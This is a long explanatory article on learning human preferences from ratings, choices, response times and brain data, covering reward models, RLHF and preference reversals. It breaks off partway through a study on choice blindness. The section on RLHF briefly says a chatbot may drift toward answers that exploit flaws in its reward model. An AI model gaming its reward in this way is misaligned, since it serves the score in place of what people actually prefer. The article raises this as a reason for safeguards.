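# Learning human preferences from behavioural and neural data

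## What counts as a preference, and what data can reveal one?

Preference learning means building models that predict which things people would rather have. The evidence comes from what people choose, say and do, and increasingly from how their bodies and brains respond. Economists fit such models to purchases, food companies to tasters' scores, and streaming services to listening histories. AI chatbot developers fit them to people's judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the chatbot towards answers that the model scores highly.

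A preference is a disposition to rank one option above another. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from choices, reports or bodily responses, each of which could have other causes. Suppose a listener, Ana, has two songs on her phone. Song A is a bright pop single that was played everywhere last summer, and song B is a slow ballad her sister used to play.

| Kind of data | What it might record | What else could explain it |
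| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | Ana gives A 7 out of 10 and B 6 | She wants to seem up to date |
| Choice | She plays A | A was at the top of the list |
| Replay | She plays B four times in a week | She fell asleep with B on repeat |
| Gaze | Her eyes rest longer on A's cover | A's cover is brighter |
| Heartbeat | Her heart speeds up during B | B brings back a bad memory |
| Brain scan | A region that responds to reward is more active before A | She knows A better and can anticipate its chorus |
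| Focus-group remark | She tells six strangers that B is "better made" | The person before her praised B |

The rating and the remark are stated preferences, meaning what a person says she likes or would choose. The choice yields a revealed preference, which is what her choices imply she likes, given assumptions about how she chooses. Replays, gaze, heartbeats and brain activity are implicit feedback, which is evidence she gives without being asked. The third column matters in practice, since people may attend to something simply because it stands out or outrages them, as Leiva, Traver and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing*.

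### Choosing, saying, wanting, enjoying, valuing

Each song is ahead on some rows of the table. Ana is contradicting herself only if all the rows measure the same thing, and we have good reason to think they don't.

Hausman (2012) observed in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that English speakers use "prefer" for several different relations. When he says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food, he means that the dog enjoys it more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it superior, regardless of what she enjoys. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad just wants to know which she chooses. Hausman's fourth use, favouring, as when an employer gives preference to some applicants, does not arise with songs. He argues that economists should use the word for the most complete judgement of superiority, a ranking that takes in every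 consideration the person thinks relevant. Making such a ranking is harder than comparing enjoyment, and leaves more room for error.

Some economists tried to leave out the mental part. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice alone, but most of his colleagues did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). In one of the entry's examples, a polite dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, but would take it if the bowl also held an orange. Her liking for apples is the same in both cases, so an observer who inferred it from her choices would be wrong in one of them. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize to win in a lottery.

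Five things need separate names. Choosing is Ana's act of pressing play. Saying is what she tells a researcher or a friend. Wanting is the pull she feels towards a song before it plays. Enjoying, which neuroscientists call liking, is the pleasure she gets while it plays. Valuing on reflection is the ranking she would stand by after thinking it over.

Data on that last kind are the hardest to get. Philosophers have defined it as what a person would prefer after deliberating thoroughly, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. According to the encyclopedia entry, though, there seems to be no easy way to work out what those preferences would be. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) replaces the ideal reasoner with the person's later self. It defines "reflective endorsement" as how much someone supports what happened during a period, judging by the preferences she holds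 at the end of it. Researchers can ask her, but the answer depends on when they ask. If a music service spent a year reshaping Ana's taste, she might endorse what it did because her taste had changed.

People also choose for reasons that have little to do with their own good. Ana may play B because her sister is in the car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a reason to doubt that any one notion of preference can closely match both what people choose and what is good for them.

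### What the brain recordings pick up

Three instruments supply most of the brain data. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It follows changes within thousandths of a second, but the signal is faint against background noise and researchers struggle to tell which region produced it. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to track blood oxygen near the brain's surface, which changes over seconds. EEG and fNIRS both fit into a cap that a person can wear at a desk, and cost far less than a scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain, including deep structures. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used fMRI to record activity in cubes two millimetres across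 every two seconds, although blood oxygen responds several seconds after the brain activity. The participant has to lie still inside a large magnet, and the researcher has to pay for the machine and for people who can run it.

Being able to locate brain activity matters for studying the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that becomes more active when a person anticipates reward. fNIRS cannot measure activity that deep, and EEG cannot reliably isolate its signal, so most claims about it in humans rest on fMRI. Some also rest on positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a mildly radioactive tracer that binds to the receptors for one chemical messenger.

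### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that the chemical messenger dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The psychologist Kent Berridge believed this too, until his own experiments on rats contradicted it (Robinson and Berridge, 2024, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*). Rats cannot rate a taste, but they lick their lips at sweetness and gape at bitterness, much as human infants do. If dopamine produced pleasure, drugs that block it should have reduced the lip-licking, but they did not.

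Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring dorsal striatum never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as usual, which is a sign of pleasure. The licking did not seem to be a fixed reflex, because the same rats could learn to dislike the taste and then gaped at it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without increasing their signs of pleasure. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting and that liking depends on something else.

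The evidence from people is similar, at least for food and drugs. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They reported that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

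That last result explains why Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means the urge, to distinguish it from wanting as a conscious goal. He also describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw smiling or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who had seen smiles poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more and offered to pay more for it. Their reports of their own mood did not change, so a questionnaire about mood would have missed the effect.

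Wanting and liking overlap in the brain, so a scan can't tell them apart by location alone. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes experiments in which researchers injected an opioid drug at many points in the medial shell of the rat's nucleus accumbens. In a "hotspot" of about one cubic millimetre, the drug tripled the signs of liking for sugar. Elsewhere in the shell, it left liking unchanged or reduced it. Yet injections at every site, including the hotspot, raised food intake to between two and eight times the normal level. The human nucleus accumbens is larger than a rat's, but fMRI records blood oxygen, which does not identify the chemistry behind it. In human listeners, activity in the nucleus accumbens is associated with both liking and wanting. It correlates with how much a person likes a piece of music, according to *Biological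 principles for music and mental health*, and it also predicts how much money people will bid for one.

In a study of music, dopamine affected pleasure as well as motivation, whereas the rat evidence suggests it should affect only motivation. Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, gave 27 healthy people a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it and a placebo in three double-blind sessions. The first drug increased both the pleasure of listening and the motivation to hear more, and the second reduced both. According to McGill University's *Dopamine and reward responses to music causally linked*, the increase in motivation included willingness to buy a song.

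Later PET work has not settled whether dopamine tracks enjoyment. Fritz and colleagues played 15 people pieces of music in their original form and in a continuously dissonant version. The listeners rated the originals 83.5 out of 100 for pleasantness and the dissonant versions 30.5. The dopamine measure in the striatum, the larger region that contains the nucleus accumbens, differed slightly between music and silence but was the same for both kinds of music, which fits the view that dopamine does not track enjoyment. But the sample was small, and the tracer covered only one type of dopamine receptor. The brain's own opioids are the usual candidate for the chemistry of liking. In *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues (2025) scanned 15 women listening to music they had chosen and found that an opioid measure in the nucleus accumbens varied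 with how many chills the music gave them. They also report that one drug trial found that blocking opioids dulled musical pleasure, while two later trials found no effect on the pleasure people felt.

The evidence that wanting and liking can separate looks solid for sweet tastes and drugs, but unsettled for songs. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* points out that the two generally rise and fall together, with addiction as the clearest exception. Ana's four replays of B are therefore probably a fair sign that she enjoys it, though they are weaker evidence if the service has learned to prompt her when she finds it hardest to resist.

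### Value, noise, and whose value it is

Suppose Ana values option A slightly more than option B. She will still sometimes choose B because she is tired, distracted or in an odd mood. Economists handle this with a random-utility model, in which each option has an underlying value for the chooser, chance raises or lowers that value on each occasion, and she takes the option with the higher result. When the underlying values are far apart, she chooses the same option nearly every time, and when they are close, her choices approach a coin toss. How often she picks A therefore indicates the size of the gap: six times in ten implies a small gap, and nineteen times in twenty a large one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns such proportions into scores. All this assumes that the underlying values stay the same from one choice to the next, which they may not.

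The value itself has two parts. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, write the utility of an option *o* to an individual *i* as

U<sub>io</sub> = V<sub>ao</sub> + V<sub>io</sub>

where V<sub>ao</sub> is the value that people have in common and V<sub>io</sub> is the value peculiar to this person. Say that A's chorus gives it a shared value of 6 and that B's is 4. Ana has a history with B that adds 2 for her and for nobody else. The public will clearly favour A, and Ana, with 6 for each song before chance comes in, will toss a coin. A record company that wants to know what will sell should treat her history with B as a nuisance. A service that recommends music to Ana should care about little else.

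Researchers can estimate shared and private taste by having the same people rate the same items twice. Shared taste makes an item score high with everyone, private taste makes it score high with one person both times, and the rest of the variation is noise. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* splits ratings in this way, with separate terms for the judge, the item, the session and each pairing of these. A common summary is the "beholder index", the private share of repeatable taste, so a value above 0.50 means private taste outweighs shared taste. The index is a rough guide, and *Warm, lively, rough?* reports its index values without margins of error because the standard ways of calculating those margins are unreliable here. It also treats its comparisons between groups as purely descriptive.

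How much of a judgement is shared and how much is individual depends heavily on the question. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compares how well people agree with one another and how well they agree with themselves on a second occasion. When people rated the gender of unfamiliar faces, the correlation was 0.79 between people and 0.87 within the same person, so nearly all the stable variation in the ratings was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62, so a good deal of the stable variation was individual.

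Average ratings hide differences in individual taste. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the researchers repeatedly split the people who had rated a set of images for beauty into two random halves. The average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.976, but in the same data, one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40. Averaging over many people cancels out individual taste along with the noise. A data set can therefore be excellent evidence of what the public finds beautiful but poor evidence of what a particular person does.

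Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a measurement captures what the researcher intends to measure. A count of Ana's replays could be perfectly reliable but invalid as a measure of enjoyment if wanting rather than enjoyment drives the replays. Low reliability also limits how well any model can match human judgements, and this limit is called the noise ceiling.

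### Reward models

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score new items by how much people would prefer them. For a chatbot, the judgements usually come from annotators, whom developers pay to judge AI outputs. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. Developers then take a language model, replace the part that produces words with one that produces a single number, and adjust the model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Training uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

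Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Without it, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chatbot may drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. They describe RLHF as another instance of the random-utility problem, which is to infer a hidden value from noisy comparisons by people who differ.

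Some philosophers and AI researchers object to making preferences the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic in accounts of what human values are, how people come to know them, or what an AI system should satisfy. A narrower problem is that the standard reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is reading. Its training therefore treats a disagreement between two annotators with different tastes the same way as one caused by a misclick.

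## How is a model of someone's preferences fitted to their choices?

Most models of choice start from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option gets a score, and the probability that someone chooses A over B depends only on how far A's score is ahead:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Inverting the function gives the gap, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses.

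Suppose another listener, Ben, hears songs in pairs and says which he would rather hear again. He picks A over B in 8 of 10 trials, so A leads B by ln(8/2) = 1.39. He picks B over C in 6 of 10, so B leads C by ln(6/4) = 0.41. Adding the gaps puts A ahead of C by ln 6 = 1.79, so the formula gives a probability of 6/7 that Ben would choose A over C, even though he has never compared those two songs.

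As with a reward model, adding ten to all three scores would not change the predicted choices, so the scores cannot show whether Ben likes any of the songs or dislikes them all.

With many items and many comparisons, no set of scores will match every proportion. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the whole record of choices most probable. If people choose as the formula assumes, this recovers the true scores given enough data, according to research reviewed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026).

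### Cycles and crowds

People's choices don't always fit a model that gives each option a single score. Ben might prefer song A to song B for the voice, B to C for the beat, and C to A for the words. If he makes each of these choices 7 times in 10, the best the model can do is give all three songs the same score and predict a 50% chance for each song in every pair, which misses a strong and regular pattern in his choices.

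*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for this, which adds up the logarithms of the odds for each pair around the loop. Scores can reproduce the choices perfectly only if every such sum is zero. In Ben's cycle each step contributes 0.85, so the total is 2.54. Some newer models take both options as input together and can represent a cycle, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the computation needed to rank with them grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ranking 64 chatbot answers would take 2,016 paired judgements, while an ordinary reward model needs 64 scores.

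Pooling choices from people with different preferences can also make a model rank options differently from the group's average preference, which is harder to notice. Imagine 60 listeners who each prefer A by 2 points and 40 who each prefer B by 6. On average, the group prefers B by 1.2 points. But the 60 choose A 88% of the time, and the 40 can't choose B more than 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it. A therefore wins 53% of the comparisons, and a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all of them puts A slightly ahead.

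More data would not help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) explains that even with unlimited choices, the pooled model converges on a ranking by how often options win, which can differ from the ranking by average value. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices are also not enough to identify what kinds of people are in the pool, and that researchers would need people to rank three or more answers at a time.

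Choices that pass the cycle test can still misrepresent what annotators prefer. If annotators habitually favour short answers or familiar layouts, Bradley–Terry scores can fit that habit perfectly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that the resulting ranking can be the reverse of the one the annotators would reach if they paid full attention.

### Scoring things nobody has compared

A table of scores for individual items has no score for a new item, such as a newly released song. The simplest solution is to describe each item by features such as tempo and loudness, and to fit a weight for each feature instead of a score for each item. The model can then score any new song whose features are known. For text, nobody can list the right features in advance, so developers use a neural network to compute the score directly from the words.

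Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For a question *x*, a chosen answer *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub>, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard loss as

L = −log σ( r(x, y<sub>w</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>l</sub>) )

averaged over all the pairs, where *r* is the network's score and σ is the logistic function. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If the two are level it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer trails by 2 it is 2.13. Training nudges the network's internal weights to bring the average down. The strength of the nudge equals the probability that the network gave to the wrong answer: 0.12 in the case where it was right by 2 points, and 0.88 where it was wrong by 2. A mislabelled pair can therefore push hard in the wrong direction.

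*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Unlike in Ben's ten trials, annotators usually see each pair of answers only once, so the data contain no proportion to convert into a score difference. The network has to estimate how strong a preference is from other pairs that it treats as similar.

### Borrowing from other people

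A single network fitted to everyone's choices captures only shared taste. A separate network for each person would also capture individual taste, but it would need thousands of comparisons from each of them, and hardly anyone will make that many. Streaming services and online shops have long handled this problem with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's unknown preferences from the choices of people with similar records. If most listeners who agree with Ben about 30 songs also love a 31st, he will probably like it too.

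The same approach works for reward models. *CoPL* (2025) builds a network linking users to the answers they have judged. When a new user judges a few answers, the system combines the profiles of existing users with similar preferences into a starting profile for the new user.

*LoRe* (2025) takes a more compact route, known as a low-rank model. It learns a small set of reward functions that everybody shares, and gives each user *u* a short list of weights:

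r<sub>u</sub>(x, y) = w<sub>u1</sub>R<sub>1</sub>(x, y) + w<sub>u2</sub>R<sub>2</sub>(x, y) + … + w<sub>uB</sub>R<sub>B</sub>(x, y)

One shared function might respond mostly to brevity and another to warmth, though the functions need not match qualities that have names. Suppose one answer scores 3 on brevity and 1 on warmth, and its rival scores 1 and 4. A user with weights of 1 and 0.2 gives the answers 3.2 and 1.8, while a user with weights of 0.2 and 1 gives them 1.6 and 4.2. Once the shared functions have been learned, only the weights have to be estimated for a new user, so a handful of comparisons can be enough. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) does something similar inside the network, building each person's adjustments to the reward model from one common set of parts.

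These methods can find a person's private taste only if someone else in the data shares it. Nobody else shares Ana's fondness for the ballad her sister used to play, so adding more listeners to the data would not reveal it.

It is also unclear how much the comparisons add when other evidence about a person is available. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested several personal reward models on data from Amazon, Yelp and Google. Each system picked the best of 64 candidate texts for a user. A ranker that used only the user's profile, with no preference labels, did as well as the strongest of the low-rank-style models, which had been fitted to that user's own labelled comparisons. Asking a language model to judge in the persona of the user captured only 1–2% of the possible gain over picking at random. But the benchmark scored the texts by how closely their wording overlapped with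 a reference text, and a user might well prefer something worded differently.

### What response times add

If Ben picks A over B ten times out of ten, we can't tell from his choices alone whether he prefers it mildly or overwhelmingly. The best-fitting difference in value between A and B is infinite. How quickly he chose might help us estimate the strength of his preference.

Psychologists describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. Ben's leaning starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a rate *v*, the difference in value between the two, while random noise jostles it back and forth. He chooses A when the leaning reaches a threshold *a*, or B when it reaches −*a*. The model implies two formulas:

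P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2av</sup>)

average decision time = (a / v) tanh(av)

The upper formula is Bradley–Terry again, with the gap multiplied by 2*a*. The lower one carries the new information. With the threshold set at 1, and time in the model's own units, they give:

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
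| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

An observer would need hundreds of choices to tell a difference of 2 from a difference of 4 using the choices alone, but the decision time is half as long when the difference is 4. A simple way to find *v*/*a*, the strength of the preference relative to the threshold, is to count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, then divide the average choice by the average time.

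Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, built a learning system on that shortcut. The system asks a series of questions and must identify a person's favourite option within a time budget. They first tested it on artificial problems, each with ten options and 50 questions. When preferences were strong, the version that used only choices got worse at finding the favourite, because nearly every answer was predictable. Adding decision times fixed this. When preferences were weak, decision times helped little but did no harm.

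They then used three datasets from real people. In one, 42 people chose between gambles on food, answering 60 to 200 questions each. In another, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack ten times, answering yes or no. Adding response times consistently reduced errors in all three datasets. It also worked better than using choices alone and concentrating on near-ties, where choices are most informative. Near-ties take people longest to answer, so they use up the available time, and the system can't identify them in advance.

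These results come from simulated answers, not from running the system on the 42 and 31 people. Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's records, then used it to simulate that person's answers 300 times for each method and budget. Because the simulated answers followed the model that the method assumes, the experiment shows how much response times would help if the model were right, using realistic settings for each person. It doesn't test whether the model is right.

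In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) worked out how much adding response times to choices could help. With choices alone, the error grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, but with response times it grows far more slowly. In the simplest case, with one comparison repeated many times and the threshold at 1, their formulas imply that choices alone need about 7 times as many answers to reach the same precision when the difference in value is 2, and about 186 times as many when it is 4. Sawarni and colleagues also designed a loss that tolerates moderate errors in the estimated times and works for neural reward models as well as weighted features.

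Response times could also help with the crowd of 100 listeners. The 40 who strongly prefer B would answer in less than half the time the others take, which would show how much they care. Echenique and colleagues proved that if everyone has the same threshold, choices and times together can recover the average preference even when each anonymous person answers only once. They tested this on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They first fitted each person separately and averaged the results to get a target, then tried to recover it from anonymous samples. On a measure where 1 means the estimate points in exactly the same direction as the target, the method with times reached about 0.998, while choices alone levelled off at 0.993–0.994. Choices alone were therefore already close, with an error of six or seven degrees, and adding times reduced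 it to under four.

The evidence is weaker for the judgements that train chatbots. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones, without assuming an exact formula. Comparing annotators only with themselves keeps a naturally quick person from seeming to have strong preferences about everything. On simulated data, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61–83% as many comparisons.

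Response times turned out to be useless as a sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a collection of judgements about chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers. The likely reason is that the recorded times also included rating the strength of the preference, filling in categories and writing justifications. Reading speed and the length of the answers probably matter too. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was more useful. Using it as the sign of strength raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using the workers' own ratings of whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. But measuring agreement requires four judgements per pair, while response times can be recorded with almost no extra effort.

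Response times look promising for quick choices between simple things, such as snacks. For long texts, I would want a dataset with reliable timing before concluding anything. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard chatbot datasets do not record response times.

### From choices to sequences of actions

Some actions make sense only as steps towards something later. If Ana walks past two bus stops to reach a third, she may want a seat that she can get only there, and she probably isn't walking for its own sake. A model that treated each step as a separate choice would wrongly assign value to the walking itself.

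Inverse reinforcement learning deals with such cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and finds behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed methods for inferring the reward function from the behaviour. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the early methods chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A rule like this is needed because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that assigns zero to every action fits any behaviour, including Ana's, because it makes every way of behaving equally good.

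People also make mistakes, which a method that expects perfect behaviour can't account for. Later methods mostly assume "noisy rationality", where the probability of a course of action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. With only two courses of action, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The same model therefore covers Ben's choices between songs and Ana's walk to the bus stop, and it treats errors in both as random slips that become rarer as the stakes rise.

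### Wanting badly or planning badly

Armstrong and Mindermann challenge that assumption. Suppose Ana listens to music until two in the morning before work. Her behaviour would be the same whether she values the music more than the sleep or values the sleep more but is bad at stopping.

A person can be modelled as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because one can stipulate a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere.

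The real contribution of the paper is to show that simplicity makes matters worse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. But several absurd explanations need only a line or two more than that:

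- Ana wants nothing, and her planner always produces what she does.
- Ana wants exactly what she does at every moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- Ana wants the opposite of what she does at every moment, and she is perfectly irrational.

A sensible account would be longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer a sensible account over the version that reverses both the wants and the planner.

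Observing Ana for longer would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Other parts of the argument are less secure. Program length depends on the programming language, and the claim that sensible accounts are long is a conjecture supported by examples. I find the conjecture easy to believe, since people have argued for thousands of years about what counts as rational without finding a short formula.

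The ambiguity doesn't matter for prediction alone, because all the explanations lead to the same predicted behaviour. A record company can sell Ana music at two in the morning without knowing whether she will regret it. But the ambiguity does matter for a system meant to help her get what she wants more effectively than she does herself, because the system should lengthen the playlist under one explanation and switch off the speaker under another.

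**Added assumptions.** One reply is to assume something about the planner, usually that it is noisily rational. This rules out the absurd explanations. But if Ana stays up late every night, the model treats her repeated mistake as strong evidence that she doesn't care about sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the need for assumptions, and call them "normative" because they have to include judgements about what counts as reasonable. People evidently share many such judgements, since they often agree about when a friend is being foolish. But the judgements also vary between cultures and even with the order of questions in a survey.

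**Known errors.** A more careful version builds specific biases into the planner. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, estimating the biases and preferences together. This would handle Ana's late nights well if she has one of those biases, but it would not handle a bias that nobody listed. Someone also has to decide what is a bias and what is a taste, which people can dispute. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a puzzle of choice under risk in 1974, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A newer approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour. This reduces the need for a list of biases but still depends on the starting point.

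The most practical solution is to collect other data along with choices, such as response times. For example, one person might have a difference in value of 1 and a threshold of 1, while a more cautious person has a difference of 0.5 and a threshold of 2. Both choose the better option 88% of the time, so choices alone cannot separate what they want from how they decide. But the cautious person takes four times as long, so response times can distinguish them.

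A majority of choices can mislead if the noise is lopsided. Ben might choose song A six times in ten by a small margin and song B four times in ten by a large one, in which case B has the higher value on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that his choices of B would then be fast. If they are slow enough, the observer can rule this out and conclude that Ben prefers A, without assuming any particular shape for the noise. Response times can also reveal a preference between two songs that Ben never compared. If he is slow to choose a third song over A but quick to choose it over B, then A is probably closer to the third song in value, and so better than B.

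These methods replace an assumption about noise with the assumption that people decide faster when the options are further apart in value. The new assumption is much better because experimenters have confirmed the pattern many times, in judgements of numbers as well as in choices of favourite colours. But an extra form to fill in can easily make it fail, as MultiPref shows. Asking Ana what she wants is a good idea for the same reason and has the same limit. What she says is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too, unless the observer assumes that she usually means what she says.

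## Do people have stable preferences to measure?

The models in the previous section assume that Ben values each song before anyone asks him, even if his choices are noisy. Since the 1960s, political scientists and psychologists have collected evidence that people often have no such value beforehand. They answer because someone asked, and build the answer from whatever the question brings to mind.

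### Answers without opinions

Researchers interviewed the same Americans about public policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many people changed sides between interviews. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, doubted that they had changed their minds. He tried a "black-and-white" model in which each person either has a fixed opinion or answers at random, so anyone who switches sides must be guessing. On a two-sided question, people who guess will repeat their answer half the time. If 20% of people switch, another 20% have probably guessed the same way twice, and only 60% have a fixed opinion.

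The model could fit some of the data. Political scientists use the term "non-attitudes" for answers from people who have no opinion but want to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to reject the thesis that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. Its main objection was that people can give different answers at different times without lacking an attitude or answering at random. Someone mildly in favour of a policy might say no after reading a bad news story. It is hard to distinguish a mild opinion from none with only a few interviews per person, and most data on chatbot answers have the same problem.

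### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with similar average winnings. One pair looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
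| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

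Students chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. Carelessness would have produced about as many contradictions in each direction. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. They rated how strongly they preferred the safe bet on a four-point scale, and averaged 3.10 when their prices contradicted their choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

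Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. The students' prices for long shots were on average $3.56 above what the bets were worth. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more attention to the chance of winning. Reversals were less common but still occurred when other students named buying prices, which tend to be lower.

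In a third experiment, 14 men played for real money on a roulette wheel, after careful instructions and several opportunities to reconsider. Six reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. The researchers then tried to talk 11 of the men out of these reversals. They explained how someone could sell a man the long shot at his own high price, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, buy that back at his lower price and start again. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this scheme. The other two refused to change theirs, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

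Lichtenstein and Slovic published one student's record with a transcript of his interview. He chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, yet he priced the long shot higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points against 400 for the safe bet. Each method consistently favoured a different bet, so repeating either one would not have exposed the problem. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that casino customers in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences.

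More recent work suggests that preference reversals come mostly from the pricing task. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, asked 101 people to choose between a bet and a sure sum, using nine sums from £4 to £12 and repeating each choice four times. The sum at which someone takes the bet half the time measures what the bet is worth to that person. Across their two experiments, reversals largely disappeared when they inferred values from these choices, but were common when the same people stated the values directly. People's choices were noisy but mostly coherent, which is a good reason to build preference models from pairwise comparisons and to be careful about mixing them with ratings or stated prices.

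### Defending a choice one did not make

People often fail to notice when the option they chose in a comparison is swapped for the one they rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Counting every later sign of detection raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different.

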